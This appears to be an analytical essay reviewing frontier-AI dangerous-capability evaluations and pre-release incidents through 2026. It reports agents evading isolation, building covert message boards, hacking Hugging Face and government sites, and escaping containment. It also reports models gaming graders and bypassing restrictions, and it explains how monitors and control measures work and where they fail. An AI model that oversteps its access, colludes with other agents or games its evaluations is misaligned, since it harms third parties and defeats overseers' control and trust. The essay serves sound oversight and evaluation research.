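ARC Evals tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy themselves without human help, and the models failed to do so. The testers could not fine-tune the models and had no access to the final version, which OpenAI said had improvements that might matter for such tasks, such as being able to take in more text at once.

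Nothing GPT-4 did after its release in March 2023 contradicted the result, but this is weak evidence that the test was reliable. Even a test that misses half of all dangerous models would have passed GPT-4, because GPT-4 wasn't dangerous in this way. The case matters mostly as a precedent, because OpenAI let outsiders look for a specific danger before release.

### Biological weapons in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stronger than those on any of its earlier models. Some were meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These included classifiers, separate programs that monitored conversations and blocked a narrow class of dangerous answers. Other safeguards protected the model's parameters from theft. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that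 stored the parameters, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file.

Anthropic acted because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, though it had not determined that Opus 4 needed these measures. In one of its trials, people without relevant expertise wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had help from Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. That is a large effect on written plans, but it does not show how many of those people could have carried them out.

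Three months before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need the stronger safeguards, but that models in the near future might. It decided then to start putting them in place, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It applied them to Opus 4, but released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the older standard.

The preparation worked well, since the safeguards were ready when Anthropic wanted them. The forecast's accuracy is much harder to judge, because Anthropic predicted only that a model *might* soon be dangerous and later concluded only that one might be. The security measures may have come late, because Anthropic's account ties them to the launch, but someone could have stolen the model's parameters at any time after training.

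OpenAI did something similar a few weeks later. In June 2025 it announced that it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level in biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer, and treated it as "High". The company said it was being cautious and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons for longer, had reached the alert threshold for help with these weapons. This report came closest to the original idea of an early warning, because the alert came when, in Google's judgement, the model had not been shown to be dangerous.

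Three companies had issued the same warning within four months. They may all have detected a real increase in their models' abilities, but their decisions weren't independent. Each knew what its competitors had announced, and a company that released a similar model without extra safeguards would have had to explain why.

Even after more testing, almost a year after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident whether its much stronger Claude Mythos Preview passed the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. It sensibly applied the safeguards anyway, but this means nobody has learned whether the May 2025 warning was correct.

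### Notices about cyberattacks

Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks before any model reached the one for weapons. Google concluded that a model could reach the danger threshold in the foreseeable future, and planned to test cyber ability more often and speed up its work on safeguards. The public had been using a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro since March 2025, about three weeks before the first model card appeared. Outsiders could not tell from Google's documents whether the warning came before release.

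In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the same alert threshold but not the danger threshold. The model solved nearly all of the hardest challenges in Google's older set. Google had by then built a harder set, and the model completed none of those challenges from start to finish. Adding the harder tasks restored some of the distance between the two thresholds, which shows how much that distance depends on the tasks testers have.

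OpenAI gave notice in December 2025 that it would plan as though each new model could reach the "High" level for cyberattacks. It supported this with scores from its capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming, scored 76% in November.

That is a rise of about 2.15 in log-odds in three months. If log-odds rose by 0.6 with each doubling of effective compute, as in the invented warning-threshold example earlier, this would take a twelvefold increase in compute. No company's first policy stated a margin large enough to cover that. The comparison is only rough, because the models differ in more than compute and the second had training aimed at long programming tasks.

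OpenAI judged its next programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below "High". In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cyberattacks, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence. OpenAI says this was also the first model it had directly trained to find software vulnerabilities, so the ability was intended and known, but it was uncertain how strong it would be.

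OpenAI also said that its staff had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training and manage its deployment. Safeguards that start at release don't cover that kind of use. By August 2026 the company was dealing with the next level up, "Critical".

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the closest so far to a real test of the 2023 argument, because the model clearly had the dangerous ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early signs during training suggested the model would be very strong in general. Anthropic was concerned enough to hold a model back, for the first time, for a 24-hour review before widespread internal use. Staff got access on 24 February.

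Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. The model could, with little human guidance, find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to defensive work.

In a technical post published with the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model for these skills and that they had followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This makes them unintended in the narrow sense that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind, although it is not very surprising that a model trained to understand and repair code also gets better at breaking it. Anthropic did find the skills before release.

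Anthropic has not disclosed whether anyone there predicted the model's skill at cyberattacks. The early signs were about general ability, and the 24-hour review was about alignment, meaning whether the model would damage internal systems, so neither was a forecast of that skill.

How sudden the change looks depends strongly on the test. In CyberGym, a model gets a general description of a known flaw in real software and has to reproduce it. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best model, succeeded on 67% of 1,507 tasks and Mythos Preview on 83%, a moderate rise of about 0.9 in log-odds.

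The results were very different for turning flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had done this with flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned the task into a formal test, using Firefox's JavaScript engine without some of the browser's other defences. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72%. If "several hundred" means 300, the log-odds of success rose by about 6. At the rate in the invented example, a rise that large would take a thousandfold increase in effective compute, far more than any developer adds from one model to the next.

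The earlier score would also have been an unreliable warning. With a success rate of two in 300, a test of 50 attempts would show no successes about 72% of the time.

The 72% is hard to take at face value, however, because almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, even when the model had started from a different one. Once a model can recognise and exploit those two, it will succeed nearly every time, so the 250 attempts are not 250 independent measurements. When Anthropic removed both flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably. That is a big improvement, but much less startling than the rise from under 1% to 72%.

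The UK government's AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, saw a similar pattern. It called Mythos Preview a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had averaged 16, so it was already getting halfway, which a tester who counted only complete attacks would have missed.

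This supports the view that many jumps have a smoother underlying trend, and it suggests that testers could have predicted this one, at least roughly.

Anthropic measured the departure from trend in general ability with AECI, its index of many benchmarks. It fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. The result was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began. The range is wide because only a few models define each line, and because few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic could calculate the ratio only once the model existed, so it could not use the ratio to predict the acceleration.

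Anthropic states explicitly that the decision to restrict the model did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff found the ability, judged it dangerous and acted outside the system of thresholds that the company had spent three years building. They deserve credit for that, but the episode gives little reason for confidence in the thresholds.

### The five questions answered

| Model and ability | Forecast before training? | Seen at a checkpoint? | Known before internal use? | Known before release? | Acted on? |
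|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, copying itself (March 2023) | Not disclosed | Tested in early versions, not found | Not disclosed | Judged absent | Nothing to act on |
| Claude Opus 4, weapons (May 2025) | Possibility raised three months before release | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Could not be ruled out | Yes, stronger safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, biological weapons (July 2025) | Possibility raised one month before release | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Could not be ruled out | Yes, stronger safeguards |
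| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyberattacks (2025) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for the first public version | Yes, more tests and faster work on safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, weapons (August 2025) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Alert threshold reached | Yes, extra precautions |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyberattacks (February 2026) | Possibility raised two months before release | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Could not be ruled out | Yes, stronger safeguards |
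| Claude Mythos Preview, cyberattacks (April 2026) | Not disclosed | General strength, yes; cyber skill, not disclosed | General strength, yes; cyber skill, not disclosed | Yes | Yes, access limited to selected partners |

The three notices in the first column came one to three months before release, which was probably too late to affect the decision to start training but left time to finish safeguards already under way. None included a predicted score for a particular model, so nobody can check how accurate they were.

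The entries in the last column all concern access and safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted warnings to lead developers to pause a run, change the training or build a weaker model. In these seven cases, no developer reported doing any of these because of a dangerous capability test. The closest example is Anthropic's 24-hour delay, which affected internal use, not training.

There may have been early warnings in cases marked "not disclosed." Anthropic tests several snapshots of each model during training and uses the trend between them in its final decision, so it may have watched the cyber scores of Mythos Preview climb for weeks. Those scores, published with dates, would be the most direct evidence on whether checkpoint tests give early warning, and publishing them would take far less work than running the tests did.

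### Tests that were too easy

Many tests stopped being useful because the models became too good at them. One was Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast that the best agents would solve between 55% and 66% of it by January 2026, depending on the setup. In April 2026, Anthropic ran 35 of the challenges ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved them every time. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer learn much about the best models from the benchmark.

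A perfect score doesn't show whether a model is slightly or far more capable than the hardest challenge requires. That difference matters a lot to someone deciding whether to release the model.

The same thing happened to Anthropic's tests of AI research. They were meant to rule out danger, on the assumption that a model that failed them could not greatly speed up research. In one test, the model has to make the code for training a small language model run faster. A fourfold speedup corresponds to four to eight hours of a person's work, and Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of almost 52 times. Because Mythos Preview and the models just before it passed the human-level thresholds, the tests could no longer rule out danger, and Anthropic stopped using the results in its decision.

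High scores on these tests also needed checking by hand. In the training task, the model moved the work outside the part of the program that the test timed. In another task, it found the data used for grading and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the affected attempts. If nobody had looked, the company would have recorded an ability that the model did not have, so testers have to watch for scores that are too high as well as too low.

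### Tests that were rushed or wrong

Anthropic acknowledged that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it had discovered oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, and it did not claim to have found them all.

One error in Anthropic's research tests was that the software limited every model to a context of 200,000 tokens, including models that could handle a million. A model could therefore fail a long task only because it ran out of context. Anthropic reran the tests on Opus 4.6, updated the scores and found that its earlier conclusions still held, but the error had already affected results for a released model.

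Limits on time and tokens also lowered scores. One group of outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. It missed the fifth partly because the experiments took so long that the testers could run only a limited number. In the outside cyber tests, the model's performance was still improving when it reached the token limit. The testers accurately described both sets of results as lower bounds, but a developer needs to know how far the model's real ability lies above them.

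For biology, the slower trials with human participants used an earlier snapshot of the model because they had to start before the final version was ready. Anthropic compared the snapshot with the final model on automated tests and found them similar. Relying on the snapshot's trial results is reasonable as long as the automated tests can detect any difference that would have changed those results.

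Outside evaluators often have even less time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to run its own tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR called the assessment preliminary. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. Evaluators working this way can spot a weak argument, but they would have trouble detecting a test that Anthropic had run badly.

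### Judgement in place of thresholds

As Anthropic ran out of tests, it relied more on the opinions of its staff. Its threshold for automated research was roughly whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. To decide whether Mythos Preview had reached it, the company surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but this time it did not.

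In a separate survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic argued that this did not make research twice as fast, because experiments also need computing power, and that doubling the speed of research would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. It also interviewed the people behind the recent advances, who said AI had not helped them much.

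The executive responsible for the policy made the final decision, a qualitative judgement based on talking to employees and watching how they worked. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It admitted that its reasons were difficult to show to outsiders.

It would be wrong to treat judgement as worthless.

Staff who use a model every day notice weaknesses that no benchmark measures, and Anthropic published several examples. In one, the model reran identical code about 160 times to get a favorable measurement by chance. But staff opinion is a poor early warning because people can report on a model only after they have used it, and a company's employees have a stake in what they report.

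METR (2026) had similar doubts about Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. It criticised the staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating an important field.

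By the summer, it was no longer clear whether the models had crossed the early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If so, this should have triggered a warning but did not.

Readers can't resolve the disagreement themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it noted that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

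### Doubts about detecting misalignment

Tests of whether a model *would* do harm have fared no better than tests of whether it could. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The three METR researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training.

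They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". More importantly for early warning, they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought, based on some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove parts, but removed nothing, and the researchers did not change their conclusions.

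Anthropic had already conceded part of the point. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might be better at acting covertly, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. METR (2026) had raised the last concern in March, warning that Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested could weaken Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment. The disagreement is therefore less about which weaknesses exist than about how much confidence remains after accounting for them.

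If the METR researchers are right that models' limited ability keeps the risk low, that protection will weaken with every stronger model. Dangerous capability tests would then be needed to detect when it was gone, but models have been getting too capable for those tests to measure.

### Warned in time, or safe anyway

Most of these models caused no known catastrophe, but that is weak evidence that the tests worked. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that a dangerous model which passes its tests causes visible harm half the time. A good test catches 90% of dangerous models, and a poor one catches 30%. The chance of seeing no harm after six releases is 98.5% with the good test and 90% with the poor one, so six releases without visible harm hardly help to tell the two tests apart.

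GPT-4 would have been safe anyway with respect to copying itself. For Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, nobody knows whether the safeguards prevented something terrible or there was nothing to prevent. Adding the safeguards did not strengthen the weak evidence of danger, but the companies were still right to add them, because a false alarm would waste some computing power and wrongly block some questions, while a missed danger could kill many people.

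Mythos Preview is different because outside testers confirmed the ability, but the benefit of restricting the model is debatable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. If a comparable model could go on general release without disaster, Anthropic may have been more careful than necessary. However, equal scores mean little on tests where both models score close to the maximum, and GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards.

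The public and the organisations that maintain its software got a warning in time, because Anthropic found the ability before release and gave defenders a head start. The warning was less timely inside the company, where staff had been using versions of the model for six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic has not disclosed when, during or before that period, anyone realised how good the model was at breaking into computers.

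## Harmful actions during training, testing and internal use

A test just before release comes too late if a model does harm during development. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, since someone might steal them, staff might misuse them, and a capable model working on company systems might do damage by itself. The 2023 papers had mentioned theft and early use by staff only briefly, as reasons to begin testing before a training run ends. Harm before release was mostly a prediction until July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

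### The break-in at Hugging Face

The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the damage came from a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never intended to release the research model.

OpenAI was training several research models as agents using reinforcement learning. For many of their tasks, it had given them no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. On 12 May an agent left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents then used the service as an unofficial message board. On 26 May one of them also reached the internet.

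An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who later ran the security response did not know about the message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the shared service until it stopped working. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed its cyber tests, and by 8 July the agents had both a message board and internet access again.

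The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to recover a hidden answer. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions elsewhere, including at Hugging Face. Axios reported that they ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. METR later counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and about 1,200 that exchanged messages and files on the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

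Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its systems, and the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI prompted staff to begin stopping the test runs. They linked the runs to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day.

The alert that ended the runs came 54 days after the first unintended internet access. During that time, OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May and more in June, but the knowledge did not reach the people who needed it, and those who investigated the June alert saw no need to stop. More frequent capability tests would not have fixed either problem.

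OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and one described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". But OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, partly using the investigation's findings, so the estimate doesn't show how well the monitors would detect new kinds of misbehaviour.

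### A test that demanded full effort

To find out everything its models could do, OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the classifiers that block dangerous activity in its products, and on models it had made less likely to refuse. The agents that did most of the damage also used an extremely large amount of reasoning. These choices make sense for estimating what an attacker could do with a stolen model, but they removed protections that might have prevented the break-in. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT could cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

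The choice of tasks made matters worse. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those 198 may have no known solution. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Testers need hard tasks, but an agent that almost never gives up will keep looking for other ways to get the answer, including some outside the test.

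OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. That should make testing safer, though it may make low scores harder to interpret. A model that stops after an hour may have reached the limit of its ability or stopped too soon.

ExploitGym's scores would also have been misleading. Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, and OpenAI's scoring program did not check how an agent had found its answer. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face because public material about the test described a stricter check that OpenAI's version lacked. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have recorded unearned successes and missed the far more alarming skill the agents were using against real systems.

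### Astra and the "Critical" level

In August, a scheduled test did give a warning. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It based this on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. Astra was not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

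A model reaches "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems;
- given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

Astra's results were too strong for OpenAI to rule out that it could do either, though OpenAI did not conclude that it could. The companies used similar reasoning in their precautionary decisions about released models, but OpenAI's 2025 framework also requires safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

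Astra is the clearest case so far of a dangerous capability evaluation changing how a developer handled an unfinished model. But a rule that takes effect only at a "Critical" rating would not have protected Hugging Face, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which took a smaller part in the break-in, had been rated only "High".

The Hugging Face incident and the results for Astra led to the first of the year's two training pauses. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it tightened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. When the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false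 alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the staff on call needed a reason to stop the test.

### The September pause and the new reviews

The August measures did not prevent another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September and that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI later said the resulting pause ran from that day to 1 October. An Associated Press story, KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead dates the decision to 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents exceeded their instructions on federal government websites. In both accounts, incidents prompted the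 pause. OpenAI also said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

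OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. During research, training runs without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

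The review before staff use extends a step OpenAI had already taken with Astra. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) reported in September that Astra had to undergo an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos Preview for a similar purpose in February. Such a review protects the company's systems from a model that staff are about to use, but it would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face or the September escape, because both models were still at the research stage. At that stage, safety depends on isolation, monitoring and a working way to stop the model.

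The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI began stopping the runs 22 days after the June alert, so a faster switch would have made little difference unless OpenAI had also decided sooner to use it.

### Other tests that reached real systems

Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had incidents during testing. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after someone mistakenly gave them internet access, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Meta disclosed in August that a model in development had hacked a third party's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, attributes this to a configuration error by an independent testing company working with Meta.

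In October 2026, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Government testers have had trouble too. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Having outsiders run the tests therefore does not remove the danger, and may increase it if their security is weaker than the developer's.

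A less serious case involved a model that OpenAI had trained to work on one problem for a very long time. In an internal evaluation, the model had to improve its method for a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to report its results only on an internal messaging system. Instead, the model spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions, then submitted its results publicly, as the competition's instructions called for. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen the method and used it in later record attempts.

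OpenAI paused internal access to that model after this and other incidents. It turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of each one alone. Then it replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. This is a useful way to learn from incidents, but replaying known failures is a fairly easy test for safeguards designed in response to them.

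Realistic cyber tests are difficult to run safely, partly because of cost. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) describes an outside evaluator who wanted to test whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that doing so responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier company suggested having its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but the model would be probing other people's software without their consent.

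### Tests and incidents as sources of warning

Of the main events of 2026, only the one involving Astra began with a warning from a scheduled test.

| Event | Stage of the model | What gave the warning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model for very long tasks | Limited internal use | Unwanted actions that existing tests had not captured |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning, then capability tests | Staff observations, an outage and security alerts |
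| Anthropic's and Meta's unauthorised access | Testing before release | The incidents themselves |
| Astra and the "Critical" level | Development | Scheduled cyber tests and expert assessment |
| Escape of 20 September | Training | The escape itself |

This tally probably understates how well scheduled tests work, because when a test leads a developer to fix a problem quietly, there is no incident and often nothing to publish. Even so, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The number of incidents suggests that the problem is not limited to the company in the Hugging Face case.

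The tests of Astra measured capability. A company with accurate capability scores could still have been unprepared for the other cases, which depended on propensity. After the break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. A test of this kind might have given warning beforehand.

### Examining the whole training run

Some evaluators concluded that outsiders should examine models long before release. Axios quoted Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, as saying that external deployment was "just no longer the important barrier for harm". Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes the argument most fully. It appeared 16 days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in.

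The argument is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers would not want while hiding its intentions or abilities. Testers can catch a finished model scheming if it misbehaves openly, or if they understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Final tests therefore fail when a model is both careful about when it misbehaves and hard to understand. The model might not have been both throughout training, so an earlier checkpoint could have shown the unwanted goal plainly before further training removed the visible signs. Apollo Research thinks scheming is probably substantially easier to detect partway through training, though it is very uncertain about this.

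If staff respond to alarming reasoning at one checkpoint after another by adding training examples with better reasoning, they may teach the model to sound harmless without making it harmless. Each repair is reasonable, but together they can cause the same problem as changing the training until a model passes a test.

Apollo Research therefore proposes three kinds of outside access, each of which would reveal something that the finished model might not:

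- **Checkpoints.** Evaluators test unfinished models for tendencies such as seeking power or behaving well only to influence training.
- **Training data.** Evaluators inspect the examples, tasks and rewards, along with records of what the model did during training.
- **Decisions.** The developer keeps a log of what it noticed during the run and what it changed in response.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports this proposal, though for a different reason. OpenAI did not plan to release the model, so a rule requiring a test before release would never have applied to it. A final test would not have had to uncover hidden scheming, because the agents' reasoning was readable.

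OpenAI later found from its training records that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common over the course of a run that contributed to the model. Training had sometimes reinforced the cheating. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a program obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. Regular checkpoint tests for these tendencies might have shown the rise, and someone inspecting the training data might have found the rewards driving it. It is less clear that an outsider would have noticed in time, because OpenAI's own staff had the same records and found the trend only after the break-in, when they knew what to look for.

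The AI Security Institute has suggested timing tests by events that could raise the risk, such as a model in training outperforming all earlier models on general benchmarks. This trigger would apply to research models as well as products. But it would miss a model like the one behind the break-in if that model was unusually persistent but not unusually strong on the benchmarks.

### Delay, compute, secrecy and independence

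Apollo Research expects these assessments to cause little delay because they can run alongside training, while testing a finished model holds up its release. This is probably true of the assessments themselves, but acting on a bad result can take much longer. OpenAI reports that meeting its new security standards was very costly and delayed frontier research. In mid-August, much of its work with Astra was still waiting to move to more secure systems.

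Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, where inference means running models to produce outputs. At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million on monitored inference would spend about another $20 million on monitoring it.

False alarms add to the burden. If a developer ran a million agent sessions a day and its monitors wrongly flagged one in 10,000, staff would face 100 false alarms daily, each with a 30-minute deadline. OpenAI tries to avoid this by running detectors that use little compute all the time and passing only suspicious cases to slower automated investigators that use more. Problems the detectors miss don't reach the investigators.

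Secrecy is harder to handle because the most useful evidence is often the most valuable to competitors. Apollo Research distinguishes between information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, and information that someone could pass on in a few sentences, such as the design of an algorithm. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much can leave, but it has to rely on confidentiality agreements for an algorithm, because evaluators could remember it. Apollo Research suggests starting with old training runs or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints. Old runs would be safer for the developer, but they could only help evaluators develop their methods, since any warning about the old model would come too late.

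Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. A developer who sees them could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would lose much of their meaning. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that any workable arrangement has to protect both the developer and the evaluator. Protecting the questions matters more for tests during training than for a single test before release, because the developer may run the same questions on many checkpoints.

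Giving evaluators more access to a company can make them less independent of it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the break-in, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could study the incident far more closely than outsiders could, but six days is short for an incident involving about 1,200 agents, and they began only after the harm. Evaluators who work inside a company permanently, as Anthropic plans, would have more time and could follow a run as it happens, but they would also depend on the company for access and might come to share its assumptions.

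The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. That is true, but Apollo Research points out that a company's own staff also have less reason to look for problems that won't affect the product. Apollo plans to conduct outside assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and analyse the training data.

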